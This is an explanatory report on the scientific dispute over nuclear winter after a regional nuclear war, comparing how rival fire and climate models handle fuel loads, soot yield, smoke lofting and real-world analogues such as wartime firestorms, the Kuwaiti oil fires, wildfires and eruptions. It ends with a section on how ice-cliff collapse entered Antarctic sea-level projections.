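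They first repeated the earlier work by placing 5 million tonnes of soot between about 9 and 13 kilometres up, and found effects on temperature and rainfall similar to those in the published studies. Their own simulated fires produced not much less soot, about 3.7 million tonnes, but the vast majority of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where weather could remove it. The effect on global surface temperature was much smaller and stood out from natural variation only in the first five years, and they concluded that "none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter effect."

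The simulated fire burned in a suburb of Atlanta, Georgia. Hess explains that the group had data on buildings, vegetation and fuel there, and that as members of a weapons laboratory they were reluctant to choose a foreign city as a target. The fire covered 10 by 10 kilometres and had 400,000 ignition points. For the climate model, the group used the soot from 11 minutes of the fire and counted all the burned fuel as soot.

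### The exchange over the fires

Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen published a comment on this study in 2019, and the Los Alamos group answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* Robock's group complained mainly about fuel. They calculated that the suburb held an average of about 9 kilograms of fuel per square metre, and only 1.4 kilograms in the central 13 square kilometres. Toon's estimates for the top 50 targets in India and Pakistan run from 126 to 945 kilograms. The suburban figure is not absurd, since the 1983 study used 15 kilograms for the outer parts of cities, but the question is whether the bombs would fall on places like that or on crowded centres.

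In response, the Los Alamos group simulated the fire again with about 40 and about 720 kilograms of fuel per square metre. According to Hess, about 4 times as much fuel produced roughly twice as much soot, and about 72 times as much fuel produced about six times as much. The group's explanation is that an intense fire uses up oxygen faster than the surrounding air can replace it, so much of the extra fuel does not burn.

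It was harder to resolve whether a firestorm would form, in which many fires merge into a single rising column that draws in air from all sides. A 1977 US government handbook lists four conditions for one: at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres, fires in half the buildings at once, and wind below 3.6 metres per second. Robock's group consider a firestorm like those at Hiroshima, Hamburg and Dresden the worst case. Reisner and his colleagues had called the fire in their own model a firestorm in 2018, but in the reply they agreed that it was not one. They now argued that a firestorm was unlikely in South Asian cities, because the blast would bring down concrete buildings and the rubble would smother much of what could burn.

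Los Alamos judged from Google Earth that the cities are mostly concrete, and Toon's group inferred the amount of fuel from the number of inhabitants. Neither method shows how much furniture, cladding and insulation a concrete district contains, or how much of it would burn under rubble. Hiroshima's firestorm is a weaker precedent for these cities because its buildings were largely wooden. Nagasaki had no firestorm, probably because of its uneven ground.

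Moisture also matters because water vapour condenses when damp air rises over a fire, releasing latent heat that can carry the smoke higher. The Los Alamos simulation used a dry, stable atmosphere, so it left out this extra lift. Reisner's group agreed that the point needed more research, but said that moisture could either increase or reduce the amount of soot that stays in the air, since the same clouds produce rain, which might remove more than the 20% of soot that Toon's group had assumed.

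The comment also objected that the simulated surface winds were too strong for a firestorm. This was the only one of the five points that a single number could answer, and the reply gave a speed of 2.4 metres per second, which is under the handbook's limit.

The last objection was that the simulated fire lasted only 40 minutes, whereas the great fires of the Second World War burned for hours. The Los Alamos group replied that paper and other fine fuels burn first and send up most of the soot that can reach the upper atmosphere, while furniture and thicker materials burn or smoulder later, with less heat to lift their smoke. This is plausible for a fire that has used up its oxygen. But a 40-minute run cannot show what would happen when fresh air reached the unburned fuel, so the group's claim about the later smoke rests on reasoning rather than simulation.

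### Which factors carry the disagreement

The soot that reaches the stratosphere can be written as a product:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × fraction of fuel burned × soot per unit of burned fuel × fraction lofted

The fraction lofted is the share of soot that escapes the early rain and rises. In the scenario of Toon's group, 100 bombs burn 1,300 square kilometres. For 5 million tonnes of soot to remain after a 20% loss, the fires must produce 6.25 million tonnes, or 4.8 kilograms per square metre burned. Each square metre holds 126 to 945 kilograms of fuel, so between 0.5 and 4% of the fuel has to become soot. Coupe and colleagues report that in the 2014 simulation rain removed a further 28% of the 5 million tonnes before it could rise into the stratosphere, leaving 3.6 million tonnes.

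In the Los Alamos study, a fuel load of 9.1 kilograms per square metre over 100 square kilometres gives 0.91 million tonnes of fuel per bomb, or 91 million tonnes for all 100. The fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, about 4% of the fuel. Hess reports that rain removed 78% of the low-lying soot within two months. If rain removed the same share of all the soot, 0.8 million tonnes would remain. That fits his observation that the Los Alamos soot lasted about as long as the soot in earlier studies of a 1-million-tonne release.

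| For 100 bombs of 15 kilotons | Toon's and Mills's groups | Los Alamos, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Area per bomb | 13 km² | 100 km² |
| Fuel per square metre | 126–945 kg | About 9 kg |
| Fuel that becomes soot (fraction burned × soot per unit of burned fuel) | 0.5–4% | 4% |
| Soot produced | 6.25 million tonnes | 3.7 million tonnes |
| Fraction lofted | About 58% | About 22% |
| Soot in the stratosphere | 3.6 million tonnes | 0.8 million tonnes |

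The two results differ by a factor of about four and a half, and on these figures most of the difference comes from the fraction lofted. The percentages in the third row are similar, but for opposite reasons. Toon's group assume that most of the fuel burns and a small part of it becomes soot, whereas in the Los Alamos simulation very little of the fuel burns and everything that burns counts as soot.

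Los Alamos chose that complete conversion as an upper bound. In its reply, the group estimated from measurements of burning vegetation that this overstates the soot by a factor of 10 to 100. That correction reduces its 3.7 million tonnes to between 0.04 and 0.4 million, and widens the gap in stratospheric soot to a factor of 45 to 450. The difference in lofting still accounts for less than a factor of three. The rest comes from how much fuel burns, which depends on the fuel per square metre and the fraction that catches fire. Even with 720 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the corrected Los Alamos fires would produce between 0.2 and 2 million tonnes of soot, less than the 6.25 million that Toon's group obtained with a lower average fuel load.

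The 2018 paper drew a broader conclusion from its upper bound than the bound supports. A product of several factors is at its maximum only if every factor is as high as it could be. Los Alamos used a suburban fuel load and a dry atmosphere, and neither is clearly the worst case. The critics have a similar problem, because several of their assumptions lean towards the high end, as MacCracken had complained.

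### What Livermore found

The factors in the product also affect one another. More fuel makes a hotter fire, which lifts its smoke higher, so a low fuel load reduces both the amount of smoke and the height it reaches. Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore examined this in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). They simulated the smoke plumes from single fires, varied the fuel and the weather, and passed the soot to a different climate model.

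In simulations where 10 kilograms of fuel burned on each square metre, weather quickly removed the soot and the global climate did not change. When 100 fires like the great urban firestorms of the past burned at once, with 160 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the soot reached the stratosphere and the surface cooled. ZME Science, a popular science site, reports that global temperature fell by 1 to 1.5 degrees. The soot affected sunlight for about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 years in previous simulations.

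At a suburban fuel load, the Livermore study agrees with Los Alamos. At a load typical of dense cities, it agrees with Robock's group that there would be cooling, but finds that it would not last as long. This narrows the disagreement to how much fuel would burn, which the study doesn't settle because the Livermore team chose that amount. The Los Alamos group disputes that a bombed concrete city would burn as much as the dense-city case assumes, however much fuel it contains.

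Hess describes a November 2019 seminar in which Reisner raised further doubts. Reisner's newer simulations had not produced a firestorm in Los Angeles or Chicago, even with a 100-kiloton bomb. He estimated that attackers would have to strike at least 50 to 100 cities in a region to affect the climate significantly, and he asked other scientists to help reduce the uncertainties. His colleagues were adding moisture and detailed soot chemistry to their fire model and testing whether modern building materials burn.

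### Do positions follow employers?

Ross argued in 2025 that positions on nuclear winter tend to follow institutional affiliation. The pattern is clear in the dispute over India and Pakistan. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the weapons stockpile, helped pay for the Los Alamos study, which found little danger. Robock received the Future of Life Award in 2022 for work that included popularising the science of nuclear winter. In April 2026 he spoke at an event that linked research on nuclear war to disarmament, according to *NPT side event “Effects of a Nuclear War”* (2026) by Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists that works for disarmament.

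The Livermore result is the best evidence against a simple version of the argument. The same agency sponsored the study, and the researchers also work at a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, yet they found that dense city fires could cool the planet. In the 1980s, a group at Los Alamos produced some of the main evidence for lofting.

It is also unclear which result a weapons laboratory should prefer. Ossoff (2016, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*) found that some people used the regional-war studies to argue that nuclear weapons are morally unacceptable, while others thought the studies made deterrence more important. The French and Russian governments held that the studies offered nothing new or were too inconclusive to affect policy.

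The Los Alamos group's affiliation had a documented influence on one important number, the fuel load. The group used a suburb of Atlanta partly because a weapons laboratory does not like to name a foreign target, and that choice determined the fuel load. This matters even if the group acted in good faith. But the reason for choosing a number does not show that the number is wrong. The critics made their case by comparing the suburb's fuel with that of the target cities, and they would have needed to do so whoever had run the simulation.

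### The National Academies report

The US Congress asked for an independent review in the defence authorisation act for 2021, and the National Academies published it in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. In the first phase, the committee had access to classified information so that it could evaluate models of the source term. In the second, unclassified phase, it traced the effects of using nuclear weapons through fires, smoke and climate to ecosystems and society. Radioactive fallout was outside the committee's remit.

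The committee proposed four scenarios for future modelling: a strategic exchange of 2,000 warheads between major powers, a moderate one of 400, a regional war with 150, and a single detonation. It assumed that countries would use about half their stockpiles and keep the rest in reserve. The largest scenario therefore has fewer than half as many weapons as the one behind the 150 million tonnes of soot in Coupe's simulation. The committee also wanted future scenarios to include a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets, which would lower the average soot per warhead.

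It ran no models and did not connect any of its scenarios to an outcome, so it gave no soot or cooling estimates to compare with those from Los Alamos or Robock's group. Its criticisms apply to both. It called on modellers to move beyond simple assumptions about the height at which smoke enters the atmosphere, like those in studies such as Mills's. It also noted that most models of rising smoke leave out moisture and cloud processes, as the Los Alamos simulation did.

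The National Academies committee considered climate simulation relatively robust. It found greater uncertainty about fires and their emissions, and about ecosystems and society, where human behaviour affects the outcome. Its open questions about fires include most of those in the 2019 exchange: how much fuel cities contain, how rubble burns, whether fires run short of oxygen, and how much soot rain removes. It added that historical city fires may be poor guides, because building materials and fire safety have changed.

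The committee wrote that overall uncertainty increases at every step of the chain. It does, because each step adds its own unknowns, but the effect of a particular error can shrink along the way. Once the smoke is thick, for example, an error in the estimated amount of soot makes little difference to how dark it gets in the first months, though it still affects how long the darkness lasts.

### How a model intercomparison separates the errors

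The committee mainly recommended a set of model intercomparison projects, in which researchers run different models on the same inputs. Climate scientists adopted this method when their early global models gave substantially different results, and they have since completed or begun more than 30 such projects.

Each group uses a fire model to estimate how much soot a war would send to different heights, then a climate model to estimate how much that soot would cool the Earth. If two groups disagree, the cause may lie in the fire models, the climate models or both. If both climate models are given the same soot, any difference in cooling must come from the climate models. The fire models can be tested in the same way, by giving them the same city, bomb and weather and comparing the soot they produce.

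Los Alamos had already run one such test when it put 5 million tonnes of soot high in its climate model and got cooling similar to the published results. This is good evidence that the dispute is about the fires, but weaker evidence that the cooling estimates are right, because both groups used the Community Earth System Model and would share any error in it.

Coupe and colleagues compared simulations of the US–Russian war from two unrelated climate models, but did not give the models identical inputs. In the older model, a gram of soot blocked the light falling on 5.5 square metres, and rain could not remove soot in the first 24 hours. In the newer model, a gram blocked the light falling on about 7 square metres or more, depending on the particles, and rain could remove soot immediately. Coupe's group acknowledged that this made the results somewhat less comparable. When two such runs agree,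 differences in the inputs may have cancelled out differences between the models. A comparison using the same inputs would rule that out.

The National Academies committee wanted to apply the method to every stage. Fire specialists would report the lowest and highest plausible amounts of soot, climate modellers would all run an agreed set of cases spanning that range, and agricultural modellers would then receive an agreed set of climates. Each group could see how much uncertainty its own models added, separately from the uncertainty in earlier stages. Climate modellers could calculate the cooling for 1, 5 and 20 million tonnes of soot before the dispute over concrete buildings is settled, and leave others to work out which case applies.

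The inputs would have to reflect how quantities vary together. Livermore's results suggest that a fire with little fuel produces less soot and a lower plume, so if climate modellers were given a small amount of soot with a high plume, they could be simulating a case that no fire would produce. Someone would also have to recombine the stages at the end, since the separate ranges for each stage do not give the range for the whole chain.

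An intercomparison can show where models differ, but the models may all be wrong in the same way, so the committee also asked for measurements of emissions from urban and suburban fires, better maps of urban fuel, and experiments on how fires spread. It gave the task of coordinating the fuel maps to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which funds the weapons laboratories on both sides of the argument about soot. The committee did not say which of its many recommendations should come first.

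### The UN panel

The United Nations, which last published a study of the climatic effects in 1988, is preparing a separate assessment. The General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel in December 2024. According to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the panel's 21 experts are to examine the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war, from the first days to decades later, and report to the General Assembly in 2027. They will cover radiation, which the American committee had to leave out.

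The panel first met in September 2025 and chose Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the atomic bombing of Nagasaki, as a deputy chair. He told reporters that he hoped to use science to show that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race" (The Nation, *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*, 2025). Critics who think affiliation drives the conclusions could cite his statement as readily as others cite the Los Alamos scientists' employer. The simulations of cooling and ozone loss do not by themselves establish that humans would go extinct, so the panel's treatment of food, health and trade will matter as much as its choice of climate model.

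In April 2026 the panel consulted governments, scientists and campaigners in New York. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) says experts there cited research indicating that even a limited nuclear exchange could severely affect the atmosphere and cause widespread food shortages, but it mentions no discussion of the dispute over soot. The UN scheduled further sessions in Geneva for mid-September. In November 2026, Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the panel's work as part of a continuing effort to update the science.

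## What can real fires and volcanic eruptions show about nuclear winter?

Researchers can compare parts of a nuclear winter model with past events, though they can't run a full-scale experiment. Cities have burned in wartime, forest fires have sent smoke into the stratosphere, and volcanic eruptions have cooled the Earth for years. The National Academies committee urged researchers to test their simulations against observations of wildfire smoke.

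In a nuclear winter, burning fuel would give off soot, the soot would rise into the stratosphere and stay there, and the ground would cool. Each real fire or eruption tests only one or two of these steps and leaves the others as uncertain as before. Even if observations of a forest fire proved that half of all soot reaches the stratosphere, the cooling could still be far weaker than modellers predict if a burning city gave off only a tenth of the soot they expect.

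To test one step in the chain from nuclear war to cooling, a real event only has to resemble the war in the factors that control that step. A volcanic eruption can show how temperatures respond when fine particles dim the Sun, even though it doesn't involve a burning city.

### Cities that burned in the Second World War

The wartime firestorms are the closest match to a city burning after a nuclear attack, but also the worst measured. The National Academies report gives an estimated height of 9 to 12 kilometres for the plume from the Hamburg firestorm of July 1943, close to the bottom of the stratosphere over northern Germany.

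Estimates of the height of Hiroshima's mushroom cloud differ by a factor of two. An expert committee that worked from 1988 to 1991 used a photograph taken 40 minutes after the explosion to put the top of the cloud at 8,080 metres. Researchers at Hiroshima City University later estimated 16 kilometres, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Research by Hiroshima City University reveals mushroom cloud reached height*. The lower figure puts the top in the layer of the atmosphere where weather occurs, and the higher one puts it at about the edge of the stratosphere. Both were published as heights of the mushroom cloud raised by the bomb itself, which is easily confused with smoke from the fires that followed. Gizmodo reports, citing a Los Alamos spokesman, that a well-known picture of the "mushroom cloud" actually shows smoke from those fires.

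The fuel figures are no more certain. A German fire chief put Hamburg's fuel load at 156 kilograms per square metre. A 1965 study estimated Hiroshima's at 39 kilograms, and according to the National Academies report, that estimate became the minimum fuel load in the standard criteria for a firestorm. Both sides in the argument over Indian and Pakistani cities cited a threshold of 40 kilograms, which is therefore based largely on the estimate for Hiroshima.

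In 2018, Robock and Zambri, in *Did Smoke From City Fires in World War II Cause Global Cooling?*, tried to test the whole chain from city fires to global cooling. American bombers burned 461 square kilometres of 69 Japanese cities between February and August 1945, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki produced less than 5% of the smoke. Robock and Zambri multiplied the burned area by the fuel per square metre, then assumed that 1.6% of the fuel became soot, rain left 80% of the soot in the air, and half of that reached the stratosphere. This gave about 0.5 million tonnes, which they call extremely uncertain. The paper gives the fuel load as 1.6 kilograms per square metre, but their result requires 160. With the 1965 figure of 39, the total is closer to 0.1 million tonnes.

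They then looked for the effects in measurements of sunlight that two mountain observatories, in Chile and California, made during the war. The lowest wartime readings came in 1944 and 1945, about 3 watts per square metre below a normal value of 1,358. Factory smoke could explain part of the 1944 dip. It explains the slightly larger 1945 dip less well, because industrial output was collapsing that year and pollution in the lower air lasts only about a week.

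Robock and Zambri expected the soot to cool the Earth by 0.1 to 0.2 degrees. Land temperatures worldwide fell by about 0.1 degrees in 1945, but 1945 and 1946 were not significantly colder than the previous five years. Sea temperatures could not settle the question because crews had changed how and where they measured them. Robock and Zambri concluded that they could not formally detect any cooling from the smoke, but that this did not invalidate the theory. They are right, but the predicted cooling was too small to stand out in the records, so the test could hardly have counted against the theory.

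The wartime fires also cannot serve as an independent check on the models used by Toon's group and the Livermore team, because both based their city fires partly on wartime ones.

### The Kuwaiti oil fires

The Kuwait oil fires provided a rarer kind of test, because predictions were published before the outcome was known. Early in 1991, as Iraqi forces prepared to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, Sagan and some colleagues warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. Sagan compared the possible effects to those of the Tambora eruption. The physicist Fred Singer, debating him on American television, expected the smoke to rise only about 900 metres and be washed out by rain within three to five days.

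More than 600 wells burned, some of them until November. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke flew through the smoke that spring and reported in *Science* in 1992 that the fires were giving off about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day. In parts of the Gulf region the smoke absorbed 75 to 80% of the sunlight. It rose higher than Singer had said, but it mostly stayed below about 5 kilometres and did not last long. Hobbs and Radke judged the global effects insignificant. Sagan later acknowledged in *The Demon-Haunted World* that temperatures had dropped by 4 to 6 degrees over the Gulf but that little smoke had reached the stratosphere and Asia had been spared. He wrote that he had not stressed enough how uncertain the calculations were.

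The smoke stayed low for several reasons. The wells burned as hundreds of separate fires, so no single column was as wide or as hot as a firestorm's, and each plume mixed quickly with the cooler air around it. The desert air was dry, so condensing moisture added little heat to the rising plumes. The smoke was also less black than expected, so sunlight heated and lifted it less.

These reasons make Kuwait a poor stand-in for a burning city, but most of them were given after the forecast had failed. The Kuwait fires showed that even a very large amount of oil smoke under a strong Sun may not reach the stratosphere. They also count against the judgement of scientists who had thought the smoke might rise that high.

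Observations of real fires did support the link between smoke overhead and colder ground. Robock (1991), in *Surface cooling due to forest fire smoke*, compared actual temperatures with forecast ones beneath smoke from four sets of large fires, in Canada in 1981 and 1982, in China and Siberia in 1987, and in Yellowstone in 1988. In all four, the smoke cooled the surface by day and had no effect at night, which fits the theory that smoke cools the ground by blocking sunlight. The smoke passed within days, so these cases don't test whether cooling could last for years.

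### Wildfire smoke in the stratosphere

Some forest fires are hot enough to create their own thunderstorms. The resulting cloud, called a pyrocumulonimbus, can carry smoke to the top of the troposphere, the layer where weather occurs, or into the stratosphere above it. A fire at Chisholm, Alberta, in 2001 put about as much smoke directly into the stratosphere as Robock and Zambri expect from a firestorm the size of Hiroshima's.

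In August 2017, fires in British Columbia produced a much larger plume, which satellites tracked. CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, reports that the smoke rose from 12 to 23 kilometres in two months and was still visible after eight. Discover's *Nuclear Winter Researcher* puts the smoke at about 300,000 tons, of which only about 6,000 were soot. The smoke kept rising for weeks because sunlight warmed its dark particles, as the simulations of the 1980s had predicted. The fires' own heat could not have lifted it for that long.

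Pengfei Yu and his colleagues reproduced this rise in a climate model. They estimated the soot share at about 2% by adjusting it until the simulated smoke rose as fast as the real smoke. The match is good evidence for the mechanism, but it is a weaker test than a prediction would have been, because they chose the soot share to fit the rise. At first, the simulated smoke did not fade as the real plume did. To match it, they had to let sunlight-driven chemistry slowly destroy the organic part of the smoke, the brownish carbon compounds that make up most of it. Earlier studies of nuclear winter had assumed that this part would disappear very quickly. Toon and Robock, whose own theory was being tested, were co-authors, though the satellite observations are open to anyone.

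The Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 were even larger. Their smoke climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020, and some reached 35. Yu's group could reproduce the average rise by assuming the smoke contained 2 to 2.5% soot, close to the value for the Canadian fires.

The National Academies report used these fires to estimate the fraction of smoke that reaches the stratosphere, one of the numbers on which Los Alamos and Robock's group differ. From satellite measurements of carbon gases, the committee calculated that the fires gave off 7.5 million tonnes of fine particles, give or take 5 million. Three studies had put the mass that reached the stratosphere at 0.4, 0.9 and 2.1 million tonnes, averaging 1.1 million. The committee drew many random values from both ranges, divided the mass that reached the stratosphere by the mass emitted, and got a mean fraction of 28%, with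 an uncertainty of 27 percentage points.

That mean is higher than the 15% obtained by dividing the central estimates, 1.1 by 7.5, because some of the random draws have very low emissions, which give very high fractions. Even if the 28% is accurate, it would not settle whether the 22% implied by the Los Alamos simulation or the 58% in the studies by Toon's and Mills's groups is right. It is also an average over the whole fire season, and many of the fires never produced a thunderstorm cloud. The committee expected a higher fraction for the most intense week, from 31 December to 7 January, but had no emissions data for that week alone.

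Wildfires weaken one argument against a nuclear winter, that suburbs hold too little fuel to send smoke so high. An average temperate forest holds about 11.5 kilograms of fuel per square metre and burns about 61% of it, or 7 kilograms, which is less than the Los Alamos suburb contained. Low fuel therefore does not rule out a high plume. But the Australian fires covered a far larger area than a bomb would ignite, and only some of them burned in the right weather, so they cannot show how often 13 square kilometres of suburb would produce a high plume.

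The Australian smoke also destroyed ozone through chlorine reactions on the surface of its organic particles, where chemists had not expected them. The committee noted that no published simulation of nuclear war yet included these reactions. Comparing the existing models with one another would not have exposed the omission, because they all lacked these reactions.

### Eruptions and the response of the climate

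Volcanoes test the last part of the chain. An explosive eruption blows sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it turns into sulphate droplets that reflect sunlight. Satellites have measured these droplets after many eruptions, and even fairly small eruptions have cooled the climate. In *Did bombing during second world war cool global temperatures?*, Robock (2018) cites the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which caused crop failures across the Northern Hemisphere the following year, as an analogue that supports part of the theory.

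Eruptions also show how long particles stay aloft. After recent tropical eruptions, the sulphate took about two years to fall to 37% of its starting amount. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines raised the mass of particles in the stratosphere at least tenfold. At the same rate of decline, 90% of the added mass would take more than four and a half years to disappear. Particles from eruptions at higher latitudes fall out sooner because the air there is already sinking. Smoke should also fall out sooner at higher latitudes, so a war's latitude would affect how long its nuclear winter lasted.

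Trace gases provide another check on how long soot would stay in the stratosphere. The National Academies committee compared the time air spends there, as measured from these gases, with the time in the model that several nuclear war studies have used. In many regions, air passes through the model's stratosphere too quickly. If that were the model's only error, those studies would have underestimated how long the soot stays up.

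Soot, however, heats the air around it more strongly than sulphate does. In some simulations of a regional war, parts of the stratosphere warm by as much as 80 degrees. No eruption on record has caused similar warming. Eruptions therefore best support the predictions of surface cooling when the loss of sunlight is modest. Pinatubo cooled the globe by about half a degree. A full-scale war that blocked most of the sunlight would be far outside the range in which anyone has checked the models.

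### A burning modern city

Yu told National Geographic that the Canadian plume "validates our theory", and Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that the study had verified scientists' understanding of how smoke lifts itself. This is a fair claim about self-lofting, since satellites observed two large plumes rising through more than 10 kilometres of the stratosphere.

Nobody has observed a fire like the ones in the models. The National Academies committee cautioned that even the wartime firestorms may be poor guides to how a modern city would burn. Wildfires are also a limited guide because their smoke contains little soot. The Australian plume was 2 to 2.5% soot, or roughly 25,000 tonnes, compared with 5 million tonnes in the scenario for a war between India and Pakistan. Some simulations treat the smoke from a war as pure soot, which would rise much faster and higher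 than any plume yet observed, but the committee considers the real soot share unknown.

These conclusions are compatible because they concern different links in the causal chain. Observations support the claims that sunlight heats smoke and makes it rise, that the smoke can last for months, and that it cools the ground. There is no good analogue for the first link, which is how much soot a bombed modern city would send to a given height. The rival studies disagree most about this link, so confirming the other physics has done little to settle their argument.

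Surveys of buildings can supply part of the missing data. Researchers who inventoried 35 residential buildings in Kanpur, India, in 1991 and 1992 found the equivalent of 30 kilograms of wood per square metre of floor, and researchers who later surveyed offices in Islamabad found 32. The lowest estimate by Toon's group for its main targets is 126 kilograms per square metre of ground. To hold that much at 30 kilograms per square metre of floor, a district would need buildings of more than four storeys covering all its ground, including the streets. The surveys are small and leave out vehicles, fuel stores and everything else outdoors, but they suggest that the higher estimates need better evidence than population density.

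It is harder to find out how much soot that fuel would give off. In the 1980s SCOPE called the uncertainties in the smoke from a single large urban fire "very great". An August 2026 episode of the Fire Science Show, a podcast for fire engineers, warned against relying on soot yields from small, well-ventilated tests. A fire that is short of air burns less of its fuel but usually gives off more soot from each kilogram that does burn, and nobody has measured how these two effects balance across a city.

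## How did ice-cliff collapse enter sea-level projections before it was confirmed?

Nobody has watched a tall ice cliff set off a runaway retreat of an ice sheet, just as nobody has measured the soot from a burning modern city. In 2016 two modellers nevertheless included such a retreat in a model of Antarctica, and some versions projected that the continent would add more than a metre to sea level by 2100. Coastal planners and their scientific advisers then had to decide how much to rely on that projection while other researchers tested it.

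### From a lost ice shelf to a retreating cliff

Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock hundreds or thousands of metres below sea level. At its edge, the ice thins until it floats, forming an ice shelf. The place where it begins to float is called the grounding line. A shelf that presses against a shallow ridge or the sides of a bay holds back the ice behind it.

Glaciologists already knew of one way the retreat could cause further retreat, called marine ice sheet instability. Ice flows across the grounding line much faster where the ice is thicker, and in many places the bed slopes downwards inland. When the grounding line retreats down such a slope, it reaches thicker ice, the flow speeds up, and the line retreats further.

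*Contribution of Antarctica to past and future sea-level rise* (DeConto and Pollard, 2016) added a second process, marine ice cliff instability. Warm air melts the surface of a shelf, the meltwater fills cracks and forces them open, and the shelf breaks up, as the Larsen B shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula did in 2002. The glacier behind it then ends in a bare cliff. Ice just thick enough to rest on the seabed has about a ninth of its thickness above water, so a glacier 800 metres thick leaves a cliff of about 90 metres. In cliffs taller than this, the stress exceeds the strength of the ice, about 1 megapascal, and the face collapses. If the ice behind is thicker, the next cliff is taller and collapses too. The retreat stops only if it reaches shallower ground or the climate cools enough for a new shelf to form.

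Theory supports fairly well the idea that ice cliffs have a maximum height. Researchers dispute whether one collapse would lead to another, and how fast.

### The 2016 estimate

In the model, cliffs retreat only if they stand more than 80 metres above the water, and the rate rises to a maximum of 3 kilometres a year at 100 metres. DeConto and Pollard called this maximum conservative because two glaciers that had lost their ice shelves were shedding ice faster, Jakobshavn in Greenland at up to 12 kilometres a year and Crane on the Antarctic Peninsula at about 5.

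The modellers added ice-cliff collapse because their older model simulated too little ice loss in past warm periods. During the Last Interglacial, 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, the sea stood 6 to 9.3 metres higher than today, and they calculated that Antarctica must have supplied 3.6 to 7.4 metres of that. The older model gave about 1 metre. For the warm Pliocene, about 3 million years ago, it gave 7 metres, compared with estimates of about 5 to 20 metres for Antarctica's share. With the new processes, the model gave 6 to 7.5 metres for the Last Interglacial and 11.3 metres for the Pliocene.

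The two modellers then varied three uncertain quantities: how fast warm water melts the shelves, how much meltwater deepens the cracks, and how fast cliffs can fail. They tried four values of each, which made 64 combinations, and kept those that reproduced both warm periods. Fifteen combinations passed with a Pliocene target of 10 to 20 metres, and 29 passed with a target of 5 to 15 metres.

They ran the surviving combinations forward under RCP8.5, a scenario in which greenhouse gas emissions continue unabated. With the higher target for Pliocene sea level, about 3 million years ago, Antarctica raised the sea by an average of 105 centimetres by 2100, give or take 30. With the lower target, the average was 41 centimetres less, at 64, give or take 49. These margins are standard deviations and reflect only parameter uncertainty, so they don't account for the possibility that the cliff rule itself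 was wrong.

Before DeConto and Pollard published their results, most physical models had roughly agreed with one another, according to *Evolving understanding of Antarctic ice-sheet physics and ambiguity in probabilistic sea-level projections* (2017). One put the 95th percentile of the Antarctic contribution at 30 centimetres by 2100, and another gave 39 centimetres under high emissions. DeConto and Pollard wrote that their rates of ice loss "should not be viewed as actual predictions" but as possible envelopes of behaviour. Other people soon attached probabilities to them. In 2017 Le Bars, Drijfhout and de Vries took the highest version of their results, 114 centimetres with a standard deviation of 36, and treated it as a bell curve. That gave a 65% chance of more than a metre from Antarctica alone, if the cliffs behaved as in the model.

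### Did the past require collapsing cliffs?

The fit to past climates was the main evidence for the new model, but it was weaker evidence for cliff collapse. The older model's estimate of 7 metres of sea-level rise for the Pliocene already fell within the wider range of estimates. The older model clearly failed only on the Last Interglacial, and DeConto and Pollard themselves attributed the ice loss then mainly to warm ocean water.

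Edwards, Brandon and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Antarctic ice loss due to marine ice cliff instability*, tested whether the model could match the past without cliff collapse. The full model was too slow to run thousands of times, so they built an emulator, a statistical approximation fitted to existing runs that predicts the results for new inputs. DeConto supplied extra simulations for it. Edwards's team treated all input values within the original ranges as equally likely and discarded every combination that missed the targets for the Pliocene, the Last Interglacial or the ice loss that satellites measured between 1992 and 2017. They widened each target to allow for errors in the model itself, by 5 metres for the Pliocene and 2 metres for the Last Interglacial.

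Of the combinations with collapsing cliffs, 55% passed all three tests, compared with 51% of those without. Someone who started with even odds on the process and updated on this result alone would end up at about 52%, so the tests against the past provided almost no evidence about it. The widened Pliocene range excluded no runs, and calibrating with the satellite record alone gave practically the same projections.

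Better statistics cannot fix the Pliocene test because the sea-level estimates it relies on are too uncertain. Edwards and colleagues cite reconstructions that put Antarctica's contribution anywhere from −1 to 24 metres, and one group that considers the period's sea level effectively unknown.

McSweeney (2019), in *Studies shed new light on Antarctica's future contribution to sea level rise*, reported that the 2016 figure of more than a metre was likely an "overestimate". This is right about the headline figure, but the estimates with cliff collapse did not shrink much. Under high emissions, Edwards's team got a median of 79 centimetres with cliff collapse and 21 without it. The distribution with collapse is lopsided, with a most likely value of 45 centimetres and a long tail above it, so the bell curve had exaggerated the chance of exceeding a metre, which the team put at 36% instead of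 65%. The case for assuming that the cliffs would collapse changed more than these estimates did.

The re-analysis kept most of the original model's faults. Even without collapsing cliffs, the emulated model predicts that Antarctica will raise the sea by 4 metres by 2200 under high emissions, whereas a rival model predicts 0.41 metres under somewhat lower emissions. The original may therefore respond too strongly to warm air. Its ice shelves also melt early and widely. Models that treat surface melting in more detail predict up to five or six times less of it around the Antarctic Peninsula by 2100, which would delay the first step in the sequence leading to cliff collapse.

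### Would the cliffs fail, and keep failing?

In *Marine ice cliff instability mitigated by slow removal of ice shelves* (2019), Clerc, Minchew and Behn examined how quickly a shelf would have to disappear for the cliff behind it to break. Ice responds to a sudden load like a brittle solid, but over longer periods it flows. They calculated that a 90-metre cliff fails only if the shelf vanishes in under an hour. If the removal takes more than a few days, the ice has time to relax, and the height at which a cliff fails rises to about 540 metres. By the one-ninth rule, a glacier would need to be nearly 5 kilometres thick to leave a cliff that high.

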